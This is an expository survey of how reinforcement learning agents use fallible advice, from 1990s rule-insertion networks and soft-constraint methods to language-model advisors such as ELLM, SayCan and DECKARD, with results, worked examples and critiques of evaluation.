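# Language models as fallible advisors to reinforcement learning agents

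## Advice-taking agents before language models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. It needs no examples of correct behaviour, but it often needs a very large number of trials. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to reduce that number by letting the learner take advice. Advice is outside guidance on how to act or what to aim for, and the learner may follow, revise or reject it. At first the advisor was a person who wrote rules. Since 2022 it has often been a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can be asked for goals, plans, recommended actions or code that computes rewards.

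Human advisors and language models both make mistakes. A person may misjudge a game they have only watched, and a language model may propose a step that the environment does not allow. Researchers were therefore working on how an agent can gain from advice that is often right, without losing too much when it is wrong, before language models were used as advisors. John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker" in 1958. The research most relevant to reinforcement learning came later, much of it from Richard Maclin, Jude Shavlik and their colleagues in Wisconsin.

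### The learning loop and the trouble with rare rewards

At each step the learner observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and observes the resulting state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. It learns by changing the policy to collect more reward over a whole episode, such as one game. The task reward is the reward that defines success in the task, for example a point for each goal. It excludes any reward that a designer adds only to help learning.

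Many of the early advice-taking systems used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. The estimate, or Q-value, is the total future reward that the learner expects if it takes that action in that state and carries on with its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, give the basic update. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner sets

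Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. If outcomes are partly random, the learner moves its old estimate only some of the way towards the new figure.

Suppose that entering a goal square gives a reward of 100, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The right action then has a Q-value of 100 one square from the goal, 90 two squares away, and 81 three squares away. The agent learns these values in that order, working backwards from the goal. If all its estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until it happens to reach the goal.

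To find rewards, the learner has to explore, which means taking actions that its current estimates do not favour. The usual method is to take the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and occasionally a random one. This works tolerably when rewards are frequent. When the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, the learner may explore at random for a long time before it finds anything to learn from.

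Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, measured how slowly an agent learns from a rare reward in simulated soccer. In their BreakAway task, three attackers try to score against one defender and a goalie, and the only reward is +1 for a goal. A random policy scores in about 1% of games. Their learner re-estimates its Q-values after every 25 games, and at that scoring rate a batch of 25 random games contains no goal about 78 times in 100. The learner eventually scored in around half its games, a respectable rate against hand-coded opponents, but it took about 2,000 games to get there. It has to infer from a handful of lucky shots that the point is to score. A human beginner knows this from the start, and a sentence of advice might give the learner the same knowledge.

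### Five steps from a suggestion to a change in behaviour

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, organised their system around an account of advice taking that Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow had published in 1981. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture notes on the 1994 paper, lays out the five steps and how the system carries out each of them:

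1. Obtain the advice. A human observer watches the learner and offers a suggestion whenever one seems useful.
2. Represent it. The observer writes the suggestion in a simple programming language with a fixed list of terms.
3. Turn it into usable form. A compiler translates task-specific terms, such as "near" or "surrounded", into conditions that the learner can evaluate.
4. Integrate it. The system inserts the translated advice into the neural network that computes the Q-values.
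5. Judge its value. The learner goes on training, and the rewards it receives strengthen or weaken the advice.

Errors can enter well before the fifth step, even when the advisor is right. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) aimed to let people advise soccer agents in ordinary English. The researchers collected 500 statements in CLang, the formal language of a RoboCup coaching competition, wrote English versions of them, and trained a program to translate the English back into CLang. On sentences it had not seen, the program produced a completely correct translation about a third of the time and a mostly correct one for most of the rest, but a mostly correct translation may still tell an agent to pass to the wrong player.

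Sound advice can also fail when the learner can't see enough to apply it correctly. By default, a simulated player sees only a 90-degree cone, so a rule that begins "if no opponent is within 8 metres" could fire while an opponent stands behind the player. Kuhlmann and colleagues gave their players all-round vision so that they would always judge such conditions correctly. This was reasonable for a first experiment, but it excluded a kind of failure that occurs in practice.

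### Rules as hidden units

Maclin and Shavlik used a neural network as the Q-function. Its inputs described what the agent sensed in the sectors around it, and each output gave the Q-value of one action: moving or pushing in one of four directions, or doing nothing. The observer gave advice in a language that allowed conditional rules, short plans and loops. Under one sample rule in Nandivada's notes, if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east and then north. Under another, a surrounded agent should keep pushing east and moving east as long as the rule's conditions hold.

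To put such a rule into the network, the system adds hidden units, the internal nodes between inputs and outputs. The technique extends an earlier algorithm called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) explains that KBANN sets the weights so that the network's output starts near 1 when the rules give "true" and near 0 when they give "false". For example, a rule with two conditions can be represented by a unit with a threshold of 15 that receives each condition with a weight of 10. When both conditions are true, the input exceeds the threshold by 5, and the usual S-shaped response function gives an output of about 0.99. When only one is true, the input falls short by 5 and the output is about 0.01. A link from this unit to the output for "move east" then raises the Q-value of moving east only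 in the situations the observer had in mind.

Plans of several steps need memory, so the system feeds the network a record of the previous step, including the last action and whether the plan's first unit was active. In the example with the enemy to the west, the first unit favours moving east. On the next step, a second unit detects that the plan has begun and that the agent has just moved east, and it favours moving north. Loops work similarly. An observer can also extend the definition of a term that the network already contains.

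The advice is now part of the network, and ordinary training can change it. If moving east in that situation usually ends badly, the rewards are lower than the raised Q-value predicted, and backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce error, weakens the link between the rule's unit and the action. After enough repetitions the rule has hardly any effect. Nandivada's notes call this "wash-out". Training can also repair a rule that is nearly right. Mooney and Shavlik describe how KBANN gives near-zero weights to links for conditions that a rule omits. If such a condition turns out to matter, its weight grows, and the weight of a superfluous condition can shrink until the condition has almost no effect. Because a network learns in increments, a teacher who sees it make mistakes can add new rules halfway through a run.

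According to Nandivada's account of the 1994 results, each advised agent trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice, and then trained for 2,000 more. The baseline agent trained for 3,000 episodes without advice.

| Advice added | Average total reinforcement | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Survival time (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
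| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The four gains in total reinforcement ranged from about 30% to about 52% over the baseline, and all were significant at the 99% level. Nandivada complains that the paper does not name the statistical method used to determine significance.

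The right-hand columns are arguably more informative than the headline one. Gustafson, in a student review of the same paper, doubted that the results overwhelmingly showed a more effective agent, and suspected that the added units and connections might take more training to refine. The equal amounts of training partly address the second concern, but they don't settle whether the larger network produced some of the gains regardless of the advice. However, the gains varied with the topic of the advice, which would not be expected from a general benefit of extra units, so the content of the advice seems to have changed the behaviour it addressed. ElimEnemies, whose name suggests a rule for eliminating enemies, nearly tripled the number of captures. Surrounded produced the longest survival and the smallest gain in total reinforcement.

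In a second experiment, Maclin and Shavlik inserted the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. According to Nandivada, the agents converged to the same level of reward in each case. Maclin and Shavlik (1996) extended the evaluation in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* and found that later advice could bring further gains, and that their method did better than a naive way of using the same advice. They qualified their main result, however, by saying that the learner gains "given good advice".

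### Advice as a soft constraint

Inserting rules into a network leaves the balance between advice and experience implicit, somewhere in the initial weights and the speed of training. The Wisconsin group later made it explicit. In the 2008 system of Torrey and colleagues the Q-value of each action is a weighted sum of numerical features of the state, such as distances and angles between players. The learner chooses the weights by minimising

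ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

ModelSize is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so penalizing it favors simple models that rely on few features. DataMisfit is the total absolute difference between the model's Q-values and those the learner estimates from the games it has played. AdviceMisfit measures how far the model departs from the advice. The numbers C and μ set the penalties for departing from the data and from the advice, respectively.

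A piece of advice takes the form

Bx ≤ d ⟹ Qp(x) − Qn(x) ≥ β

This means that whenever the features x of the current state satisfy the conditions Bx ≤ d, the Q-value of the preferred action p should exceed that of the other action n by at least β. The constraint is soft, so the learner may fall short of this margin, but it incurs a penalty equal to the shortfall multiplied by μ. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that in some state the evidence from play gives the preferred action a Q-value of 0.3 and the alternative 0.5. The preferred action trails by 0.2 when it should lead by 0.1, so keeping to the data adds a penalty of 0.3μ. Changing the Q-values to fit the advice increases DataMisfit instead. The optimiser looks for the Q-values with the lowest total penalty, so the advice may be followed fully, followed approximately or ignored.

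For BreakAway, the researchers supplied one rule. If the attacker with the ball is less than 10 units from a part of the goal, and the angle at the attacker between that part and the goalie is more than 40 degrees, the learner should prefer shooting at that part over every other action. Averaged over 25 runs of 3,000 games, learners with this rule were significantly more likely to score than learners without it until about 1,750 games, after which the two groups were level.

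The rule sped up learning but gave no lasting advantage, which is still a good result for a task that takes 2,000 games to learn. Faster improvement is one of three possible benefits of help that Torrey and colleagues distinguished in their 2009 chapter, along with a better start and a higher final level. Kuhlmann and colleagues found a different pattern in KeepAway, a soccer task in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. They advised a player to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres. Over five runs with the advice and five without, the advised learners consistently did better but, to the researchers' surprise, did not learn faster. An experiment that reports only one of these measures could easily miss the benefit or overstate it.

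Soft constraints also let the group use advice that no human had written. Torrey and colleagues had a program analyse what an agent had learned in one soccer task and turn it into rules for another. These rules often fit the new task only partly. In KeepAway, a good pass is one that the opponents fail to intercept, but in BreakAway it should also bring the ball nearer the goal. An agent that strictly followed the KeepAway rule would pass safely without advancing the ball. As a soft constraint, the same rule can help early on, and the agent can override it where it does not fit. In the 2008 experiments, the head start from transferred rules lasted until about 1,500, 1,750 or 2,750 games, depending on the source task. KeepAway, whose passing rule was incomplete, gave the longest head start.

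### Recovery from poor advice

All of these systems assume that a learner can recover from a bad suggestion. The most direct early evidence comes from Maclin's 1995 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, which presents RATLE, a system that accepts advice in the form of small programs and refines it through reinforcement learning. In two simulated test beds with several agents, a RATLE agent with advice outperformed both an agent without advice and an agent that received instruction but did not refine it. The second comparison matters more here because it separates the value of having advice from the value of being able to correct it. Maclin's stated aim was to let teachers give instructions that were only partially correct.

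Kuhlmann and colleagues cite the thesis for a broader claim, that an agent can recover "reasonably quickly" from poor advice, and they attach no number to it. Their own mechanism makes the path to recovery easy to see. A separate advice unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action when a rule recommends it and subtracts 2.0 when a rule warns against it. The unit itself never learns. If the advice is bad, the learner can still cancel it by driving its own estimate for that action 2.0 the other way. (Whether a bonus of this kind can change which behaviour is best in the end is the question behind potential-based shaping, a later technique for adding reward safely.)

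To unlearn a bad recommendation, the learner has to take the bad action repeatedly, which wastes time in a simulator and could break a physical machine. A mistaken prohibition would probably persist much longer than a mistaken recommendation. The learner tries a wrongly recommended action often, because the advice raised its value, and soon collects evidence against it. It avoids a wrongly prohibited action, whose value the advice lowered, so only an occasional random choice can reveal the mistake. Kuhlmann and colleagues included one prohibition among their four sample rules, against passing between two players in the same strip along the edge of the field. That rule was sensible, since noise in the simulator often carried such passes out of bounds.

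### Four lessons

Mooney and Shavlik concede that the wider effort to combine hand-written rules with learning had less lasting impact than some other research of its time, and that many current researchers may not know about it. Four lessons from the advice-taking work do not depend on its particular networks and rule languages. The evidence is stronger for some of these lessons than for others, and no single paper establishes all four.

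Earlier work offers some precedent for checking advice before using it. Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow treated judging the value of advice as a separate step. Maclin and Shavlik's system judges advice only after it has begun to influence behaviour, so it supports checking in general more than checking beforehand. The transfer work of 2008 is a better precedent. Its program generated many candidate rules and scored each against recorded games from the source task, using precision (how often the rule is right when it applies) and recall (how many of the right cases it covers). It passed on only the best-scoring rule for each skill. The check took little extra work because the games already existed, though it was imperfect, since they came from a different task from the one the advice was for.

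The lesson with the firmest support is that an agent should let experience overrule advice. The hidden units in the 1994 and 1996 work, the adjustable estimates of Kuhlmann and colleagues, and the soft constraints of Torrey and colleagues all allow this, and Maclin's thesis tested it directly by comparing refined with unrefined instruction.

The weight given to advice should depend on its reliability, meaning the probability that the advice is right. Early systems mostly did not do this. Kuhlmann and colleagues gave every rule the same weight, 2.0. In the 2009 version of the soft-constraint method, μ sensibly shrinks as the learner gains experience, but it does so on a schedule that ignores reliability. A rule that is right 95% of the time and a rule that is right 55% of the time lose influence at the same rate, and the worse rule has its greatest influence early, when the learner has the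 least evidence against it. Another of the 2008 transfer methods comes closer to weighting advice by reliability. It scores each rule by the estimated probability that following it leads to a successful game, and the agent obeys the matching rule with the highest score. The estimate comes from the old task and stays fixed in the new one. *Policy Shaping* (2013) later included the uncertainty of human feedback in a Bayesian calculation of which action is best.

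**Advice-taking systems should be tested with bad advice.** All four pieces of advice in the 1994 table helped, so the table cannot show how much a mistake would hurt performance. Kuhlmann and colleagues came a little nearer to realistic conditions by using "first thoughts" that they had not tuned for performance, though these came from people who understood the game. Towell's 1991 thesis, which describes KBANN, reported that the method was robust to errors in the initial rules, but the tests were in molecular biology, where a wrong rule leads to a misclassified example and does not steer the learner into worse situations. For agents that act, *Policy Shaping* is the clearer precedent, since it evaluated its method with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. A proper test varies how often the advisor is wrong and measures how far performance falls and how long the learner takes to recover.

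## Asking a language model for goals and plans

A language model needs no special notation for its advice, but unlike the early human advisors, it usually can't watch the learner play. It takes in text and produces text, so the designer has to describe the learner's situation in words and then connect the model's advice to something the learner can do.

To give useful advice, a language model needs a text description of the state. In a simulator, a short program can list the objects in view and fill in a template, but a robot needs an object detector or a captioning model, and these make mistakes. The language model also needs information about what the learner can do, usually a list of verbs or named skills. Without it, the model may suggest vacuuming up a spill to a robot that has no vacuum cleaner. Finally, the system needs a completion test to decide whether the learner has carried out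 the advice. If the test never registers a success, the learner gets no reward for following even perfect advice.

A language model can give the designer a few current goals, an ordered list of subgoals, a score for each available skill, or a table of dependencies. Researchers tried all four between 2022 and 2024, using methods that check the advice at different points.

### Rewarding the learner for suggested goals

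*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduces ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), a method for a learner that has no task reward during its first phase of training. Earlier methods for this situation reward the learner for reaching something new, but much of what is new is useless, such as the endlessly changing static on a television. Du and colleagues wanted the learner to practise things a person would consider worth doing, in the hope that some would help with later tasks.

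Their main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off enemies. The researchers replaced the game's all-purpose "do" action with pairs of verbs and nouns. This produced 260 possible actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a skeleton. The change gave common sense something to contribute, and it probably also made the test kinder to ELLM than the original game would have been. One cycle of the method runs as follows:

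1. A program describes in words what the player can see, what it is carrying and whether it is hungry or hurt.
2. The system sends this description to Codex, an OpenAI model, together with a list of valid verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?"
3. The model returns several short goals, such as "chop tree" and "attack cow".
4. The system deletes any goal that the learner has already achieved in the same episode.
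5. The learner acts, and a second program describes what it has just done.
6. The system compares that description with the remaining goals and pays a reward if one of them is close enough.

For the comparison, a smaller language model turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The reward is

r = max cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

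where c is the description of what the learner did, gᵢ is the i-th goal, E is the model that produces the vectors, and the cosine is 1 for identical phrases and lower for phrases that differ in meaning. The deletion in step 4 is essential. When Du and colleagues left it out, the learner repeated a few easy goals and explored little else.

Over five seeds (independent training runs with different random numbers), ELLM learners eventually unlocked about 6 achievements per episode. Methods that rewarded only novelty stayed below 3 on average. An "oracle" that rewarded only valid goals, taken from the game's rules, reached 9. ELLM had no access to the game's list of achievements, so its lead over the novelty methods is good evidence that the language model's suggestions carried useful knowledge.

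Many of the suggestions were nevertheless bad. Du and colleagues sorted them into four classes, and did the same for a second prompt with longer instructions but two example goals instead of seven.

| Kind of goal | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: sensible, timely and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
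| Wrong for the situation (making a table without wood) | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Against common sense (mining grass) | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The learner got no reward for impossible goals and almost none for goals that were wrong for the situation, because it could hardly ever carry them out. Goals that defied common sense were rewarded more often, since the reward program checked only whether the learner had tried the action in front of the right object. With the second prompt, more than half of the rewarded goals defied common sense, yet the learner explored about as well as before. The percentage of good suggestions is therefore a poor predictor of how much the learner gains. The senseless goals probably did little harm because the learner was rewarded for each one only once per episode and so lost little time on it.

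The model's omissions did more lasting damage. It never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone. A learner that depends on suggestions for its reward therefore has no incentive to make one, much as if the model had mistakenly forbidden it.

Some of the useful knowledge also came from the researchers. Under the main prompt, the learner earned rewards for ten good goals, six of which were among the seven examples the researchers wrote into that prompt. The result with the second prompt makes this less worrying, although that prompt explicitly told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft.

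The clearest sign that accuracy matters comes from a second environment, Housekeep, in which a simulated robot must put misplaced household objects where people would normally keep them. The system asked a model a yes-or-no question about every pairing of object and place. The model recognised 85.7% and 87.5% of the correct placements in the first two tasks, but only 50% and 66.7% in the other two. Learners rewarded according to its answers did much better during pretraining on the first two tasks. Four tasks that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for a general rule, but the difference is in the expected direction.

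Du and colleagues also tested unreliable descriptions. They trained a captioning model on 847 human labels and 900 synthetic ones and used its captions to decide whether the learner had reached a goal. The model missed 11% of achievements on average, but it missed every instance of "chop grass" because the human captions mentioned collecting a sapling. It also rewarded achievements that had not happened when their descriptions shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". Performance fell but remained fairly good over three seeds.

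Pretraining is useful only if it helps with a real task afterwards. In Crafter, continuing to train the same network on a new task worked badly, and learners often stopped moving around to interact with objects. Training a new learner and drawing half of its exploratory actions from the pretrained policy worked better. Results varied widely between tasks and seeds, but ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks.

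### Weighting a skill by its chance of success

ELLM leaves the learner to find out which goals it can reach. A robot in a kitchen can't afford so many failed attempts. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore checked each suggestion just before the robot acted on it. Their system, SayCan, gives the robot a fixed set of skills that it has already learned, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". At every step it computes

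score(skill) = P(useful next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

and executes the skill with the highest score.

The language model supplies the first probability. The system computes how likely the model is to produce each skill's description as the next line of a plan, rather than letting it write a plan freely, so the result is always on the list. The second probability comes from reinforcement learning. If a skill earns a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, and later rewards are not discounted, then the expected total reward equals the probability of success. The value that a reinforcement learner already estimates can therefore also be used to check whether a skill is feasible.

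Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the success estimates are 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The system then adds this step to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" has the highest score.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Three people rated each plan and each execution, and two had to agree on a success. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were right and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimate, only 67% of the plans were right, so the estimate cut the failures by half. The paper's introduction says this kind of grounding nearly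 doubles performance, which is more than the planning figures support. The estimate made the largest difference on 11 instructions whose correct answer depended on the current state of the robot or the kitchen, where it raised the success rate from 18% to 64%.

Good advice must be useful as well as feasible, and 65% of the remaining errors came from the language model. On long instructions it often stopped too early, for example after the robot had fetched one of two objects. An estimate of whether a skill will succeed can't show that a necessary step is missing. The system could also choose its next skill without information that the last one had failed, as Ahn and colleagues note. The success estimates were slightly indirect, since they came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, while the robot acted with better-performing policies trained to imitate demonstrations.

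The robot performed better with a better language model. With FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters, 70% of plans were correct and the robot completed 61% of the instructions, compared with 84% and 74% with PaLM.

### Correcting a guessed recipe book

To make a stone pickaxe in Minecraft, a player has to collect logs, turn them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine cobblestone with it. A learner that explores at random will almost never complete this sequence. But the recipes are widely available online, and a language model has probably learned many of them.

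Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, asked Codex for the recipes before training and did not consult it again. Their agent, DECKARD, turned the answers into a graph in which each item points to the items that require it. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of the graph's 391 items, and both the right ingredients and the right quantities for 55%. It did better on the 37 items that lead to tools, where those figures were 81% and 69%.

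DECKARD treats this graph as a hypothesis and alternates between two phases. In the Dream phase, it looks for items that the graph places one step beyond those it has already made. If it has a target item, it keeps only the candidates that the graph places on the path to that target. For example, an agent that can make planks could try to make a door or a stick, but if its target is a pickaxe, it keeps only the stick, which is part of a pickaxe. In the Wake phase, the agent carries out the steps it knows and explores until it obtains the new item or runs out of time. If it succeeds, it marks the item as verified, records how it actually obtained it and begins to train a separate policy for that subgoal. If it has tried every candidate a set number of times without success, it stops favouring the graph's predictions and explores from everything it has verified.

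This last rule lets DECKARD recover from errors in the graph. For instance, the model's graph wrongly listed glass as an item that a player can pick up without crafting it. DECKARD failed to find any, but eventually made glass another way and added the correct recipe. DECKARD corrects advice by replacing one readable statement about the game with another, whereas Maclin's agents did so by adjusting network weights.

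DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps, while a version without the language model needed 32 million. Most of the difference came from training fewer policies. DECKARD learned to collect only the items that the recipe required, while the unguided version learned to collect an average of fifteen different items on the way to the pickaxe. Both versions reached the same final success rate, so the advice sped up learning but did not improve the final result, as with the shooting rule in BreakAway.

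Nottingham and colleagues also made the advice worse on purpose, which the early work mostly neglected to do. They started from the true graph and inserted or deleted a growing share of its links, with at least three seeds for each kind and rate of error. Even with large errors, the agent still learned faster than it did without guidance. This test is a strength of the study, though the errors were simpler than those a model would make, since every inserted link added sand to a recipe. A language model's mistakes are more likely to cluster, for example by getting a whole family of items wrong, which could block a route that scattered errors leave open.

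DECKARD depends on conditions that Minecraft happens to meet. The state can be described naturally in words by listing the player's inventory, and a recipe that works once will always work. Each subgoal policy also started from a network trained on videos of people playing the game.

### The case for outside checkers

SayCan filters advice with a learned estimate, and DECKARD corrects it by trial and error. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that the language model should propose plans and something outside it should decide whether they are correct.

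Kambhampati and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between knowing what a task involves and assembling that knowledge into a plan that works. A model may correctly state that a traveller needs a flight and a hotel, yet book the hotel for the night before the flight lands. They think many claims about planning ability confuse the two, because the tests involve a single subgoal, an environment that tolerates mistakes, or a person who quietly fixes the plan through repeated prompts.

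Their evidence came from the models of the time. In one set of experiments, only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model tested, could be carried out and reached the goal. On 600 block-stacking problems, without worked examples, GPT-4 solved about 35% and Claude 3 Opus 59.3%. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, GPT-4 solved one problem and Claude 3 Opus none. Renaming doesn't change the logic of the problems or affect a conventional planning program, so the drop suggests that these models were recalling familiar plans more than working them out.

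A language model may not be able to check its own work reliably, even though checking is often easier than solving. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that checking is easier for a procedure that reasons through the problem, but need not be for one that retrieves likely text. Their example is graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse. It sometimes produced a correct colouring, failed to identify it as correct and replaced it with a wrong one.

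The proposed framework is a loop in which the model produces a candidate plan and a set of critics examine it. Some critics are verifiers, which are programs or simulators that test whether the plan is correct. Others judge style, and a language model may take that role. If a verifier rejects the plan, the system returns the errors to the model and requests another plan. The loop succeeds only if the model eventually produces a correct one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, success rose to 82% in the block-stacking problems and 70% in a logistics domain, but it reached only about 10% with misleading names.

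Kambhampati and colleagues concede that conventional planning software can be far more efficient on problems it can represent. The case for the language-model loop is that it also handles problems too loosely specified for a conventional planner, such as a trip with a budget and a wish for varied sights. On a travel-planning benchmark where the best prompting methods solved 0.7% of the problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the loop improved performance about sixfold in ten rounds, though the score was still low.

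The claim that language models cannot plan rests on figures from models released by mid-2024, and those figures don't show what later models can do. The recommendation to use an outside checker doesn't depend on them. It holds whenever a model is sometimes wrong and a failure would be worse than the effort of checking. But a checker can only guarantee that a plan works under its own description of the domain. If that description is wrong, perhaps because a language model helped write it, a plan that passes the check can still fail.

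### Plans with and without a verifier

Unlike the planning systems in this argument, a reinforcement learner tests advice by acting on it, so it is unclear whether checking the advice first helps. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), including Kambhampati, studied this question with four language models in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

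The language model had to write plans at two levels of detail. In three small tasks from BabyAI, a family of grid worlds, it had to list individual moves such as "turn left" and "move forward". In three longer tasks, called Household, Mario and Minecraft, it had to list only subgoals, such as picking up a key or opening a door. In each case, the model first gave the whole plan at once, without any check. It then gave a plan one step at a time, while a verifier rejected any step that the rules did not allow and the system asked again.

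When the models planned individual moves without the verifier, only two of the twelve combinations of model and task produced a plan that reached the goal, both in a room without obstacles. With the verifier, all four models reached the goal in that room, and most did so in a task with lava to avoid, but only GPT-3.5 completed the task with a key and a door. The checked plans were often longer than necessary. In the empty room, GPT-3.5's checked plans averaged 20 steps, while its successful unchecked plans took 5. The verifier checked only whether moves were legal, not whether they were useful, so a model could turn back and forth until it had used up its allowance of queries.

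For subgoals, the verifier often seemed to make things worse. These are the average fractions of subgoals reached over three runs by the two models with a complete set of scores:

| Task | Claude Haiku, whole plan | Claude Haiku, stepwise with verifier | Llama 3 8B, whole plan | Llama 3 8B, stepwise with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Mario | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
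| Minecraft | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The models were asked for a whole plan without the verifier but for one step at a time with it, so this result is not evidence against checking. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that whole plans are easier for some models. In a fairer comparison, the model would write a complete plan, the verifier would check it, and the model would revise it. GPT-4o also showed the opposite pattern in Minecraft, where it reached every subgoal with the verifier and has no score without it.

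The researchers then turned the plans into reward shaping, which means adding extra reward to the task reward in order to speed up learning. For a list of subgoals, the extra reward on moving from state s to state s′ was

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ counts how many of the plan's subgoals the state satisfies. A learner that picks up the right key gains a point, and if it could undo a subgoal it would lose the point again. For a list of individual moves, the system gave a score to each combination of state and action that appeared in the plan.

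Over five runs, complete plans brought the largest improvements. They helped most in the BabyAI task with the key and the door, and hardly at all in the empty room, which a learner can solve quickly without help. Incomplete plans helped only when they were made of subgoals rather than individual moves. A plan that achieved just one of the four or five subgoals still helped the learner beat ordinary Q-learning. This is plausible, because picking up the key is progress whichever route the learner took, while a list of moves applies only along one path, and chance can push the learner off it.

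Subgoals are much easier for a designer to check than individual moves. Verifying every move requires a program that already encodes the rules of the environment, while verifying subgoals often requires only the order in which they must happen. Even a partly wrong list of subgoals may help the agent.

### Well-formed advice and correct advice

After these early systems, the time and money needed for repeated queries became a lasting concern. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that using language models directly to retrain a policy for complex tasks takes a prohibitive amount of both. Methods differ greatly in how often they query the model. DECKARD collects all its advice before training, while ELLM's basic design calls for new suggestions at every step, though storing answers can reduce the number of queries.

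Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, combined several of the earlier ideas in one design. A language model writes a list of subgoals, the learner receives the current subgoal along with its observation, and a completion test determines when to move on to the next. Their main contribution is a mathematical claim that a suitable form of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged even if the model's scores are wrong. They also examined the planner by itself, before any reinforcement learning, and that audit is more useful for judging the plans a language model returns.

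The audit tested Qwen-2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on 20 tasks from MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds closely related to BabyAI. The researchers wrote a reference list of subgoals for each task. The program could extract at least one subgoal from each of the 20 outputs, but on average the plans covered only 54.8% of the reference subgoals. The plans contained an average of 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the reference lists, and an average of 5.3 matched nothing in the reference.

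The first figure, for parsing, shows only that the advice arrives as a list of short instructions that software can process. It doesn't show whether the advice is correct or whether the learner can carry it out, so a designer who looked at nothing else would wrongly conclude that the planner worked perfectly. For example, "Turn left to face the wall" is a well-formed instruction that a MiniGrid agent can easily follow, but it may contribute nothing to the task. The same gap between valid and useful steps appeared in SayCan, which guarantees that every step is on the robot's list of skills, and in the BabyAI plans full of legal moves that led nowhere.

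The coverage figure is approximate. The program counted a subgoal as a match if it contained at least half of the significant words in a reference subgoal. By that rule, "drop the key" matches "pick up the key", because "key" is one of the two words that count, but "open the gate" does not match "unlock the door". An extra subgoal may also be harmless, or a helpful detail that the reference list left out. Testing one fairly small model on twenty tasks is not enough to establish how reliable language models are in general, and stronger models would presumably score higher. The difference between 100% and 54.8% is still large enough to show that the two properties need to be measured separately.

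In a small experiment, Hounwanou and colleagues trained a standard learner and an advised one on a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, for 30,000 steps and three seeds each. They turned off the shaping because it needed about two model queries per step and would have taken weeks on their hardware. The standard learner succeeded in 28.1% of its later episodes and the advised one in 9.3%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the task usually takes about 500,000 steps to learn, so the results don't show whether the advice did harm.

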